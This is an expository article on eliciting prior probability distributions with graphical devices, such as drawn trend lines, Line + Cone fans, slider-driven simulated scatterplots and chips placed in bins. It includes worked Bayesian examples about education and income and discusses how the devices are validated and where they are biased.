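# Eliciting prior beliefs with graphical devices: methods, calibration and biases

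## Prior beliefs about relationships and why researchers elicit them with pictures

Prior elicitation means turning what a person believes about an unknown quantity into a probability distribution. Statisticians call this distribution a prior because it describes what the person believed before seeing the data in question. In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) define prior elicitation to include both gathering information from the person and computing a well-defined distribution from the answers. Often the unknown quantity is a single number, such as the share of patients who will develop blood clots on a new drug. It can also be a relationship between two variables, such as how income changes with education. Most people have some opinion about such a relationship, but few could write it down as a distribution, so researchers have built graphical devices.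 The person draws a line, moves sliders, fills bins with markers or builds an imagined dataset, and software turns the result into a prior.

### One respondent and Bayes' rule

Suppose a respondent believes that people with more education tend to earn more. Asked how much more they earn for each extra year of schooling, she guesses about 400 dollars a month, but she is not very sure. With income in thousands of dollars a month, her guess is a slope of 0.4, where the slope is the difference in income associated with one more year of schooling. Her prior is the probability distribution that describes her belief about this slope. If it is normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2, she thinks the slope is about 68 per cent likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and about 95 per cent likely to lie between 0 and 0.8.

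Now she sees a small survey. It puts the slope at 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2, which is roughly how far an estimate from a survey of that size tends to fall from the truth through the luck of sampling. Bayes' rule gives the distribution that she ought to hold afterwards, her posterior:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here θ is the unknown slope, y is the data, and p(θ) is the prior. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is how probable the survey's result would be if the slope were θ, and p(y) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. So each possible slope gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the survey's result.

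When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, the rule reduces to a weighted average. The weight on each side is one divided by its squared standard deviation (or standard error), a quantity that statisticians call precision. In this case both weights are 1/0.2² = 25, which gives

posterior mean = (25 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.1) / (25 + 25) = 0.25

posterior standard deviation = 1/√(25 + 25) ≈ 0.14

The respondent should move her estimate halfway towards the survey's and end up more certain than her own opinion or the survey alone would have made her.

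The width of the prior matters here as much as its centre. If her best guess had still been 0.4 but with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same survey should have moved her only to 0.34. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it should have moved her to 0.16. A researcher who records only her best guess therefore cannot work out what she should conclude from the data. The size of the survey matters too. A larger survey, with a standard error of 0.05, should move her from her original prior to about 0.12, so that her prior has little effect on the result. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that the likelihood dominates when data are plentiful and the choice of prior becomes important when they are scarce.

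### Direction, slope and scatter

If the respondent says that she is "unsure" about education and income, she could mean at least three different things.

She might be unsure of the direction (whether income rises or falls with education) or of the slope itself. She is almost sure of the direction, since her prior puts about 98 per cent of the probability on a positive slope. The standard deviation of 0.2 measures her uncertainty about the slope. One kind of uncertainty can fall while the other rises. After the survey her distribution is narrower, so she knows the slope better, but the probability of a negative slope has gone up from about 2 per cent to about 4 per cent because the centre has moved closer to zero.

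The remaining kind of uncertainty concerns scatter, meaning how widely individual people spread around the line. The usual regression model separates it out:

income = α + β × years of schooling + ε

The slope is β, and ε, which has standard deviation σ, is everything else about a person's income. The respondent could be certain that β is 0.4 and still expect two people with the same schooling to earn very different amounts. If σ is 3 (3,000 dollars a month), the median gap between two such people is about 2,900 dollars a month.

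Researchers can also ask about the difference between two observations to learn how much scatter an expert expects, without mentioning variances. In *Eliciting a Prior Distribution for the Error Variance in Normal Linear Models*, Elfadaly and Garthwaite have an expert imagine two observations with identical values on every predictor and give her median for the difference between them. Their program then shows her some made-up differences, and she gives a new median. The more she revises, the less confident she was in her first answer. From the two medians, the program calculates how much scatter she expects and how confident she is in that expectation. Elfadaly and Garthwaite note that eliciting beliefs about the error variance has received comparatively little attention, since most methods for regression concentrate on the coefficients.

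Slope and scatter together determine the correlation, which measures how tightly the two variables go together on a scale from -1 to 1. If years of schooling have a standard deviation of 2.5, a slope of 0.4 with σ = 3 gives a correlation of about 0.32. Halving the scatter while keeping the same slope raises the correlation to about 0.55. If respondents are asked how "strong" the relationship is, it is therefore unclear whether they should report the slope or the correlation.

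Her belief about scatter also affects how much she should learn, so two people with the same prior about the slope can properly disagree after seeing the same picture. Suppose a researcher shows her only a fitted line with a slope of 0.1 and tells her that it comes from 36 people. If she thinks σ is 3, she should give that slope a standard error of 0.2, and her updated estimate should be 0.25, as before. If she thinks σ is 1.5, the standard error is 0.1 and her updated estimate should be 0.16.

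### What researchers want the priors for

One use of elicited priors is in Bayesian analysis, which needs a prior for every unknown quantity in its model. An expert's knowledge can supply these priors, but eliciting them is worthwhile mostly when data are scarce. Falconer and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know the probability that its new security system will fail. The relevant data would be successful break-ins, but the company would change the system after a break-in anyway, so the decision rests almost entirely on the prior. Few analysts elicit priors formally. Mikkola and colleagues find that only a tiny share of the people who regularly build Bayesian models use the existing elicitation tools, and that most analysts set priors using ad hoc procedures and personal experience.

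Researchers also elicit priors to study judgement. In *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019) elicited each participant's prior, showed the participant a chart, and elicited the belief again. They compared this second belief with the normative posterior, the posterior that Bayes' rule yields from that person's own prior and the data shown. Economists elicit beliefs for a related purpose, to find out how beliefs affect decisions.

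The two uses have somewhat different requirements. An analyst who wants a prior for a model would want an expert's biases removed before using the distribution. For a psychologist, those biases are part of the subject, so a procedure that corrects them spoils the measurement. Researchers do not always make clear which use they have in mind, and the same device can be good for one and poor for the other.

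### Why not simply ask for numbers

The alternative, asking for the distribution directly, is difficult. *PriorWeaver* (2025), by Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, presents a tool in which analysts build an imagined dataset, and illustrates the difficulty with education and income. An analyst may know that education has a moderate positive effect on income, but to use this in a model she has to state a distribution for the coefficient of education on income, given age, such as a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. That coefficient exists only inside the model, so nobody has ever observed one.

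People also seem to use probabilities imprecisely when a question demands them. Mikkola and colleagues note that most people will produce a probability if asked, but that the answer may come from very superficial thinking. In a small exercise reported in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019), participants on a training course imagined driving a customer to Heathrow Airport and gave an upper limit for the journey time. Some were first asked for a time they were 95 per cent confident of staying below, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of staying below. The average first answer was about 90 minutes in both groups. O'Hagan stresses that this was a single small sample, but the result suggests that "95 per cent" meant little more to these people than "very likely".

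Eliciting beliefs about relationships adds further difficulties. Psychologists who study beliefs about correlation used to ask first for the direction and then for a rating of strength, which gives a best guess but no measure of uncertainty. According to Karduni, Markant and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, most later methods relied on some knowledge of statistics, such as what a correlation coefficient means, and those that captured uncertainty took a lot of work.

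Some numerical answers are also logically impossible. A respondent may say that an income above 200,000 dollars is more likely than one above 100,000. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) point out in *Lay understanding of probability distributions* that respondents cannot make this error when they place 100 markers into bins, because every marker above 200,000 is also above 100,000.

People can misread pictures, which weakens the case for using them. Mikkola and colleagues cite research in which even people with statistical training misread probability density curves. The field also has a standing recommendation against asking for a full density at all. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, departs from it by asking experts to name example values and say how plausible each one is. Pitcan treats these plausibilities as noisy and calculates how noisy they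 can be before they stop helping. For the distributions studied, the limit is an error of roughly 60 per cent.

### From the 1960s to drawn charts

The view of probability as a personal degree of belief goes back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, but according to O'Hagan, people began to take it seriously as an aid to decisions only in the 1960s and 1970s. Hahn, in *Re-examining informative prior elicitation*, traces conjugate priors to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book. These priors have the same mathematical form as the likelihood, which keeps the arithmetic for the respondent above short. Work on assessing people's priors followed within a few years, including Winkler's 1967 comparison of several ways of asking. For regression the turning point was 1980, when Kadane and colleagues published an interactive procedure in which an expert looks at hypothetical datasets and predicts outcomes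 instead of stating coefficients. Garthwaite and Dickey (1990), in *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models*, elicited opinion about both the coefficients and the experimental error. Methods soon relied more on graphics. In a program that van Lenthe (1993) describes in *A blueprint of ELI*, the person picks a curve on the screen that shows the score she would earn for each possible true value. The New York Times brought the idea to the general public in 2015 with "You Draw It", a chart on which readers drew how the chance of going to college changes with parents' income before they saw the real line. Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VIBE*, describe more than 24 such charts from news outlets. Visualization researchers have run experiments on the idea since then, first testing whether drawing a prediction helps people remember the data, and later studying devices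 that record the person's uncertainty along with the line.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005), in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, mention sceptics who doubt that anyone can, or perhaps should, elicit beliefs. The first doubt is partly justified. If a respondent's prior comes out as 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, we have no record of her belief to check it against. Van Lenthe distinguishes internal validity, the agreement between the distribution and the person's actual uncertain knowledge, from external validity, its agreement with events in the world, and concedes that internal validity is difficult to examine. Repeating the elicitation does not solve this, because a device that always adds 0.1 to the slope can still give consistent answers. Researchers instead check the elicited prior against one of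 five substitutes for the respondent's actual belief.

Researchers can run a recovery test, in which they teach people a belief and then elicit it. Goldstein and Rothschild showed people 100 numbers between 1 and 10 drawn from a bag, each for 0.6 seconds, and had them predict what another 100 draws would look like. The right answer follows from the numbers shown, so the size of the error is known. The errors come from lapses of attention and memory as well as the device's faults, but those lapses should be about the same for everyone, so comparing two ways of answering is still fair. In this experiment, drawn histograms were closer to the truth than directly stated statistics. It is harder to know whether a device that recovers a minute-old belief about numbers from a bag also recovers an opinion about education and income formed over decades.

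An elicited prior can also be checked against the facts. Suppose a census later shows that the slope is 0.05, which is 1.75 standard deviations below the respondent's best guess. Her prior made such a value unlikely but did not rule it out, so the researcher learns very little from one case and needs to check many questions. In Roger Cooke's protocol, experts also answer questions whose true values the facilitator knows, and their performance on these determines how much weight their other answers get. O'Hagan warns that researchers may tend to pick interesting questions, which often have surprising answers, and that this would make sensible people look overconfident. Researchers also cannot use the check to separate a bad device from a mistaken respondent, because even a perfect device will record a wrong prior if the respondent is wrong about education.

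In experiments like that of Kim and colleagues, the researcher elicits the belief twice and uses Bayes' rule to compute what the second answer should have been. The computation starts from the first answer, so it carries over any error in recording that answer. Suppose the respondent's real prior had a standard deviation of 0.1 but the device recorded 0.2. After seeing the survey result, she correctly moves her estimate to 0.34. The researcher expects 0.25 and concludes that she gives her prior opinion too much weight, when the whole discrepancy came from the recording error.

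A researcher can also compare the device with another method. Karduni and colleagues compared a device on which people set a line and the range around it with a series of choices between two lines. In each round, the participant picked the line more likely to represent the relationship, and that line was then paired with a new one close to it. After 100 rounds, the spread of the chosen lines approximates the person's distribution. Agreement between such different procedures is encouraging, although both could share an error. If they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, and van Lenthe reports that different techniques do elicit different distributions.

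Finally, a researcher can compare the prior from the device with the person's choices between bets. Falconer and colleagues describe a pair of bets on an event. The first wins A dollars if the event happens and loses B if it does not, and the second does the reverse. If p is the probability of the event, the first bet has the higher expected value when p is at least B/(A + B). The respondent's prior gives the event "the slope is above 0.3" a probability of about 0.69, so she should take the first bet when A = 10 and B = 20, where the threshold is 0.67, and the second when B rises to 30, where it is 0.75. These two choices would place her probability between 0.67 and 0.75. This works only if she cares about expected winnings alone, and people who dislike losing money may choose differently. A variant with a wheel of fortune avoids that problem. She chooses between a prize if the wheel stops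 on grey and the same prize if the event happens, and the researcher changes the grey area until she finds the two equally likely. Eliciting a whole distribution this way takes many rounds, and Falconer and colleagues warn that the expert may tire. Someone must also settle the bets, which for a slope means running a survey large enough to determine its value.

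## Drawing a trend line and setting its uncertainty

Drawing a line on a chart is quicker than making a long series of bets and doesn't require people to state numbers, but the line records only their best guess. To elicit a full prior, the device also needs a step in which they show how far the truth might be from the line.

### A line on a blank chart

In The New York Times' 2015 "You Draw It" chart, *How Family Income Affects Children's College Chances*, readers consider how likely children from very poor and very rich families are to go to college. Small sample lines in the introduction show some possible answers. A flat line means equal chances for everyone, while other lines show especially low chances for the poorest children, chances that level off above some income, or a spike or dip for the very richest.

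The reader then sees a chart with two labelled axes and no data. The horizontal axis shows parents' income percentile, and the vertical axis shows the percentage of children who attended college. The reader draws a line from one end to the other and can adjust it afterwards by dragging points on it. The Times gives the reader one point: 58 per cent of children from median-income families had enrolled by the age of 21, so the line should pass through 58 at the 50th percentile.

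When the reader submits her line, she sees the true line next to it, a comment on the difference (for instance, that her line was not steep enough) and a heat map of the lines that other readers drew. The true line is almost perfectly straight, rising about 0.7 percentage points with each percentile of parental income, from roughly 24 per cent for the poorest families to 93 per cent for the richest. The journalists and many readers had expected a more complicated shape.

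The chart records only one height for each percentile, so an economist who knows the research and a reader who is guessing leave identical records if they draw the same line. The heat map shows how much readers' best guesses differ from each other, not how certain each reader was, although it looks a little like a probability distribution.

The choice of axis also affects the shape of the line. About 2,400 dollars of annual income separates the two lowest percentiles and nearly a million separates the two highest, so the straight line would bend sharply if the axis showed dollars. Decision Science News' *Chances of going to college based on parent's income* also points out that incomes and income percentiles give different pictures. A reader who thinks in dollars has to convert her belief to percentiles before she can draw it.

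Free drawing also causes technical problems. *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data* (2023) reports an experiment in which people drew trends on plots of COVID-19 data. The researchers chose drawing over a selection of ready-made lines, partly because ready-made lines might have influenced people who had to extend a trend into the future. To get usable drawings, they had to make participants start and finish in particular zones and draw only forwards. When someone's mouse drifted backwards, the program kept the line going forwards, which produced large vertical jumps over tiny horizontal distances. Differences between participants' computers added noise.

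Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017), in *Explaining the Gap*, suggest restricting what people can draw, for example by making a line snap to the nearest grid point or letting the person change only one feature, such as the curvature. They expect these limits to reduce errors and focus attention on what matters, but also to make the task more abstract. Many people who tried their prototypes enjoyed drawing with few constraints.

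Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2022), in *You Draw It*, rebuilt the newspaper's chart as a research tool for a related task, comparing lines that people fit by eye with regression lines. People used to fit lines by eye with a string, a black thread or a ruler. The points stay visible while the person draws, so the line records what she sees in the data rather than what she believed beforehand.

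### The Line + Cone method

Karduni and colleagues designed their "Line + Cone" method to record uncertainty without requiring any knowledge of statistics. The respondent sees a red line on a chart of two variables, such as exercise and body weight, and turns it until it shows the relationship she thinks most likely. She then widens or narrows a fan of grey lines around it until they cover what the instructions call "plausible alternatives". The program samples the grey lines from a normal distribution centred on the red one and cuts off anything below -1 or above 1.

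The program records three correlations: the most likely value and the lower and upper edges of the cone. The tilt of a line can represent a correlation if both axes are in standard deviations, because the regression slope then equals the correlation, but the original units are lost. A respondent who expects monthly income to rise by 400 dollars for each year of schooling, with a scatter of 3,000 dollars, should set the line at about 0.32, and so should one who expects 200 dollars and a scatter of 1,500. A researcher who wants a prior for the slope in dollars also needs to know how much the respondent thinks incomes vary.

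The analyst also needs to know what the respondent meant by the cone. Suppose she sets the line at 0.3 and the edges at 0 and 0.6. If the edges mark a 95 per cent interval, the standard deviation of her prior is about 0.15. If she took "plausible" to mean a range that would contain the truth about two times in three, the standard deviation is about 0.3, and new data should move her estimate much further. Karduni and colleagues accept that people may be less certain than their cones indicate, and offer this as one possible reason why people in their later studies seemed to give their own priors less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

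A smaller problem is that the line doesn't mark the mean near the ends of the scale. If the line is at 0.9 and the program cuts off a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 at 1, the mean of what remains is only about 0.84. The line still marks the most likely value, but a researcher who uses it as the mean will make the prior too extreme.

In their first study, Karduni and colleagues checked Line + Cone against the task in which people choose repeatedly between two lines. They recruited 152 people online and kept 92, excluding those who failed attention checks, gave nonsensical answers or showed suspicious patterns in the choice task, such as long streaks of the same response. Each person gave beliefs about five pairs of variables with both methods, in random order. The choice task always started with one random positive line and one random negative line. They took the average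 of the lines a person chose as that person's best guess, and the middle 95 per cent of those lines as the person's range.

The table shows the correlation, across the 92 people, between the answers from the two methods.

| Pair of variables | Best guess | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and price of diamonds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Exercise and body weight | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Income and height | 0.12 | 0.27 |
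| Income and stress | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Vaccination rate and rate of illness | 0.40 | 0.39 |

All of these are statistically significant except the one for the best guess for income and height, and Karduni and colleagues conclude that the simpler method captures both people's best guesses and their uncertainty. But the agreement is weak. Even for income and stress, the best guesses from one method account for only about 20 per cent of the variation in the other. Some of this weakness may not be due to the method. If nearly everyone thinks that heavier diamonds cost more, people's answers hardly differ, and two accurate methods could still show a low correlation. The choice task is also noisy.

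The bigger limitation is that an error everyone shares doesn't affect a correlation. If every cone were half as wide as it should be, the last column would be the same. So the study supports using Line + Cone to tell more certain people from less certain ones, but it is much weaker evidence that someone who draws a cone from 0 to 0.6 holds the beliefs the researcher infers from it.

### A tilted line with simulated data

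Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, built a device that lets the respondent see the consequences of her answer. She reads a question, for example about how income relates to free time among programmers at American tech companies. She then tilts a red trend line on a scatterplot to show the relationship she expects, and moves a slider to show how uncertain she is. Meanwhile, the program fills the plot with grey points, replacing them with a new set every 200 milliseconds.

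The points come from a linear model:

y = b0 + b × x + e

b ~ normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ

b0 ~ normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1

e ~ normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5

The slope b and the scatter e work as in the regression of income on schooling, and b0 is the intercept (the height of the line where x is zero). The respondent sets μ, between -1 and 1, by tilting the line, and σ, between 0 and 1, with the slider. The designers fixed the intercept spread at 0.1 and the residual spread at 0.5. The respondent's recorded prior is therefore a normal distribution for the slope, and the rest of the model is used to draw the picture.

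Visualization researchers call this kind of animation a hypothetical outcome plot. Suppose the respondent tilts the line to a slope of 0.4 and sets σ to 0.29. In ten seconds she sees about 50 simulated samples, and in about four of them the underlying line slopes downwards. If that looks absurd to her, she can lower the slider until the downward slopes stop appearing, without thinking about a standard deviation.

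Some evidence supports showing uncertainty as separate outcomes. Hullman, Kay and colleagues (2017), in *Imagining Replications*, found that people recalled a sampling distribution (how much an experiment's result would vary across repetitions) better after seeing it as discrete outcomes than as a continuous curve. But the study tested recall, and a respondent setting a prior has to judge whether the picture matches her own beliefs. Animation probably also helps less when uncertainty is small. Karduni and colleagues suspected that viewers of their animated lines could not see small changes of angle, and a slope change from 0.40 to 0.45 turns the line by only about 2.4 degrees on equally scaled axes.

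Keeping the residual spread at 0.5 leaves the respondent with only two things to set, but it means the designers have decided how closely the points follow the line. If x has a standard deviation of 0.5, even the steepest possible line gives a correlation of only about 0.71, so someone who thinks two variables are almost perfectly correlated can't express that belief. She may also misread the slider, since Koonchanok and colleagues describe it as controlling the spread of points around the line, which in the model depends mostly on e.

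In the first test, 40 online workers used the device to answer 40 questions each. The average slopes look sensible. For example, the slope was 0.50 for a singer's social media followers and record sales, and -0.28 for phone screen time and sleep. The average uncertainty was nearly the same for every question, at around 0.29. People may really be about as unsure of one relationship as another. Or many of them may not have known what to do with the slider, in which case its starting position could have affected the answers.

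Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024), in *Trust Your Gut*, replaced the tilted line with a second slider. In a question about years of education and income, for example, the respondent sets the most likely relationship on a scale from negative to positive, then her confidence on a scale from "highly uncertain" to "highly certain", so a higher setting now means a narrower distribution. These controls have the advantage of working with any display. Some participants saw the simulated samples as scatterplots, others as bar charts of group averages, and others as icon arrays, in which each icon is one observation and its colour shows the value of y.

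The model is the same except that the residual spread is 0.45 in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, so the same slider settings produce different pictures. If x again has a standard deviation of 0.5, a slope of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.49 in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second. A respondent who matches the picture to her belief about correlation should therefore choose a flatter line in the second experiment, although her belief is the same. The 2024 paper adds to the confusion by describing μ as both the expected correlation coefficient and the expected slope.

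### What the designer has to choose

These devices differ in a few design decisions, which Mahajan and colleagues organise in their VIBE design space. They started from charts in news outlets, tried a first version on five designers, journalists and visualization experts, and revised it. A designer using it begins with a dataset and the context, which covers whose beliefs she wants, why she wants them, and whether to ask before or after people see the data. Then she makes three decisions about the interface.

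The designer of an elicitation device has to decide what to ask for, such as a single number, a ranking, a trend or a whole distribution, and whether to ask about uncertainty. Of the 24 news examples that Mahajan and colleagues classified, ten asked for a percentage or another number, five asked for a trend, and none recorded uncertainty. The designer also has to decide how people enter their answers. Sixteen of the examples used dragging, seven used clicking and one used typing. Mahajan and colleagues recommend a form that matches how people already picture the quantity, so people would draw a trend over time as a line rather than type a row of numbers. The last decision is what feedback to give. Eight examples showed readers the true data, three showed other people's answers, nine showed both and the rest gave no feedback.

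Mahajan and colleagues use the same college attendance data in an example about an imaginary magazine designer. She first sketches five buttons, ranging from "almost no relationship" to "almost completely influences". These are easy to use, but they don't show the size of the gap between rich and poor. Her second sketch, a continuous scale, has the same fault. In her third, readers choose the height of the line for the poorest families and then its slope. In a more elaborate version, they also choose a range around each.

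Of the devices described here, only this last version lets people express uncertainty about the height of the line as well as its slope. But if the software treats the two ranges as independent normal distributions, it can assign probability to impossible values. Suppose a reader puts the poorest families at 25 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and the slope at 0.7 points per percentile with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the richest families, a straight line then implies a mean of about 94 per cent and a standard deviation of about 14, so a third of the probability falls above 100 per cent, even though both of the reader's answers are reasonable.

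VIBE is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to which option is best. Mahajan and colleagues say that it does not help a designer weigh one visual form against another. They also say that visualization researchers have validated very few elicitation techniques, and they name Line + Cone as the notable exception. Karduni is an author of both the VIBE and Line + Cone papers.

Researchers need to be more careful with feedback than newspapers do, because a reader who has just learned that her line was too flat may draw the next one steeper. A researcher who asks several questions would do better to withhold the answers until the end. Predicting also changes what people take from the data. Kim and colleagues tested this in their 2017 experiment with 378 people and a chart of how Americans of different ethnicities and incomes voted in 2008. Some participants first predicted the figures for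 one ethnic group by placing points on the chart, while others copied out a paragraph of text. After seeing the real figures and doing an unrelated puzzle, everyone tried to recall them. People who had predicted were closer by 2.3 percentage points per figure than people who had only looked, and by 4.1 if they had also explained the gap between prediction and data.

When participants made their predictions in text, predicting didn't help. On an unfamiliar topic (blood glucose in mice), predicting helped only when combined with feedback or an explanation, and on a familiar one (calories in fast food) nothing helped. For about 76 per cent of the figures, people's recall was wrong in the same direction as their predictions, either too high or too low.

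Koonchanok and colleagues' 2023 experiment suggests that the effect extends to the conclusions people draw. Eighty people looked at scatterplots, many of them small and some misleading, and described the true relationship. The half who had first set a prior on the device were right 54 per cent of the time, against 44.5 per cent for the others. But the experimenters had built the "truth" for each question from the average opinion of the online workers, so reminding people of their own opinion would be expected to help, and might well hurt where popular opinion is wrong. People who had set a prior were also less willing to trust the larger samples, and one dismissed a large sample as "wrong in some sense" because it did not match his or her belief. Eliciting a prior to see how far data will change it may therefore make the respondent's belief harder to change.

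### Beliefs that do not fit a straight line

On Line + Cone and both versions of Koonchanok and colleagues' device, respondents cannot enter most of the sample shapes in the Times' introduction. Suppose a respondent thinks schooling makes no difference to income until the sixteenth year, when a degree adds 2,000 dollars a month. If equal numbers of people have each amount of schooling from 10 to 18 years, the straight line closest to this belief rises by 300 dollars a month for each year of schooling. If she sets the line there, the researcher will record that she expects every year to raise income, when she thinks only the sixteenth does. Someone who expects income to rise and then fall by the same amount has to choose a flat line, so her answer looks the same as that of a person who expects no relationship.

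A straight line was right for college attendance, but it can be wrong even for closely related questions. The Times notes that the chances of getting into the highest-quality colleges rise faster as parents' income grows.

These devices also allow only one peak. Suppose the respondent thinks it equally likely that schooling has no effect on income and that each year of it adds 600 dollars a month. The normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as her belief peaks at 300 dollars, a value she rules out, and has a standard deviation of 300 dollars. If a survey then estimates the effect at 100 dollars, with a standard error of 200, by Bayes' rule she should become about 95 per cent sure that schooling has no effect. A researcher who uses the normal distribution as the respondent's prior will instead expect her to settle on an effect of about 160 dollars.

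Averages can hide the same kind of disagreement between people. In Karduni and colleagues' second study, respondents' best guesses about the correlation between income tax rates and poverty were spread fairly evenly from -1 to 1. The mean of such answers would be near zero, although few respondents thought the two were unrelated. Koonchanok and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by also measuring how much people's answers varied and treating questions with high and low agreement separately.

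The choice task used as the benchmark for Line + Cone can in principle capture a belief with two peaks, because it makes no assumption about the belief's shape. But each new line is usually close to the last one chosen, so a person who starts near one theory may never see a line near the other.

Some proposals would give people more freedom than a fixed line shape while still recording their uncertainty. Koonchanok and colleagues mention a paintbrush with which an analyst paints where she expects the points of a scatterplot to fall, which could show a curve or two separate clusters. Kim, Reinecke and Hullman suggest asking people to draw a confidence region around a line. Such a region doesn't fully specify the belief, though. A reader who draws a band of constant width may be sure of the slope and unsure of the height, or unsure of both, because parallel lines and crossing lines can fit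 inside the same band.

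## Building a probability distribution from bins, sliders or curves

With the line-drawing devices, the software fixes the shape of the prior in advance, usually as a normal distribution. A researcher who asks about one quantity at a time, such as a share, a temperature or the correlation between schooling and income, can leave the shape to the respondent. The respondent sees a scale of possible values rather than a trend on a chart, and spreads probability along it by stacking chips, moving sliders, drawing a curve or adjusting a ready-made one.

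### Chips in bins

According to Mikkola and colleagues, Gore introduced the "roulette" method in 1987. The analyst asks the expert for the lowest and highest values the quantity could take, divides that range into bins of equal width and gives the expert a fixed number of chips to place in them. The share of chips in a bin is the expert's probability that the true value lies there. With 20 chips, a common number, each chip represents a probability of 5 per cent.

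The method doesn't need a computer. In *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons’ Beliefs*, vets recorded their beliefs about the difference in cure rates between treatments for footrot in sheep by sticking 20 five-pence coins to a laminated sheet with adhesive putty, which let them move the coins. For the European food safety opinion *Dietary reference values for sodium*, experts each built a histogram from 20 chips and then built another as a group. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* describes using chips in a procedure for eliciting beliefs about correlations.

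Suppose the respondent from the earlier examples gives 0.05 and 0.55 as the lowest and highest plausible correlations between schooling and income. The analyst makes five bins, centred on 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the respondent puts 1, 6, 6, 6 and 1 chips in them. By placing 18 of her 20 chips in the middle three bins, she gives a 90 per cent probability that the correlation lies between 0.15 and 0.45, without having to name a percentage.

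An expert can build a distribution from bins, sliders or curves only if she understands the scale. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) advises against eliciting regression coefficients directly, and recommends asking about simple quantities that experts could observe. To elicit the slope of income on years of schooling, the analyst could label the bins with differences in average monthly income between people with 16 and 12 years of schooling, then divide the answers by four.

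### From chips to a beta distribution

An analyst usually wants a smooth distribution with a formula. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the standard choice is the beta distribution, whose density is

f(x) = x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

The constant B(α, β) makes the total probability one. The two positive numbers α and β set the shape, and have nothing to do with the α and β of the regression model. If both equal 1, every value is equally likely. If both are larger than 1, the curve has a single peak, which leans towards 0 when β is larger than α. The mean and variance are

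mean = α / (α + β)

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (α + β + 1)

The method of moments chooses α and β so that these match the mean m and the variance v of the chips. Rearranging the second formula gives the sum of the two parameters, and the first formula then divides that sum between them:

α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1

α = m × (α + β)

β = (1 − m) × (α + β)

If the analyst places every chip at the midpoint of its bin, the respondent's chips have a mean of 0.3. One chip on each side is 0.2 away from the mean and six on each side are 0.1 away, so the variance is (2 × 0.04 + 12 × 0.01)/20 = 0.01. A beta distribution with this mean and variance has α + β = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20, so α = 6 and β = 14.

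The R package *bayprior* (2026) does the same calculation for a response rate with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and returns beta parameters of 7.6125 and 14.1375. The result changes slightly if the analyst instead spreads each chip evenly across its bin. The variance then rises by the squared bin width divided by 12, and the same 20 chips give parameters of about 5.5 and 12.9.

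Another way to fit the curve uses cumulative probabilities. The respondent's chips put 5 per cent of the probability below 0.15, 35 per cent below 0.25, 65 per cent below 0.35, and so on. The software finds the parameters that minimise the squared differences between these figures and the curve's cumulative probabilities. *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity* (2017) recommends this method for a ratio that cannot fall below 1 but has no upper limit. A beta distribution would not suit such a ratio, so the software fits a gamma or lognormal distribution, both of which have a long right tail, to the ratio minus one.

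### What the fitted curve loses and adds

Suppose another respondent finds two theories about schooling equally plausible, one implying a correlation of about 0.2 and the other about 0.4. She puts ten chips in the bin for each value and none between them. Her chips also have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01, so the method of moments gives the same beta distribution.

| Correlation | Chips, one peak | Chips, two peaks | Beta(6, 14) |
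|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 30% | 50% | 28% |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 30% | 0% | 37% |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 30% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 5% | 0% | 7% |

The fitted curve puts more than a third of the probability in the bin that she left empty. An analyst who used this curve as her prior would misjudge how new data should change her mind, as with the line devices that allow only one peak. Fitting by cumulative probabilities doesn't help, because no beta distribution has two peaks except at 0 and 1. The analyst would have to use a mixture of two distributions or keep the histogram.

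Mikkola and colleagues note that analysts can use the histogram itself as the prior. This preserves both peaks but gives the empty bins zero probability. Under Bayes' rule, a value with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the data show, so someone whose chips stop at 0.55 could not conclude that the correlation is 0.7, even after a census. The beta distribution puts about 1 per cent of its probability above 0.55, so data could still favour those values, although neither respondent expressed any belief in them. Bojke and colleagues prefer a smooth fitted distribution for further analysis.

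Analysts can show the expert the fitted curve and ask whether it looks right. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2016) describes doing this with cancer specialists, using a beta distribution fitted on the spot. All six who finished accepted every curve without changes. This suggests the curves had no gross errors, but an expert with fair statistical knowledge may accept any curve with its peak in roughly the right place.

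### How many chips

With 20 chips, the smallest nonzero probability an expert can assign is 5 per cent. An expert who thinks a very high value has a 1 per cent chance must either give it no chips or overstate its probability fivefold.

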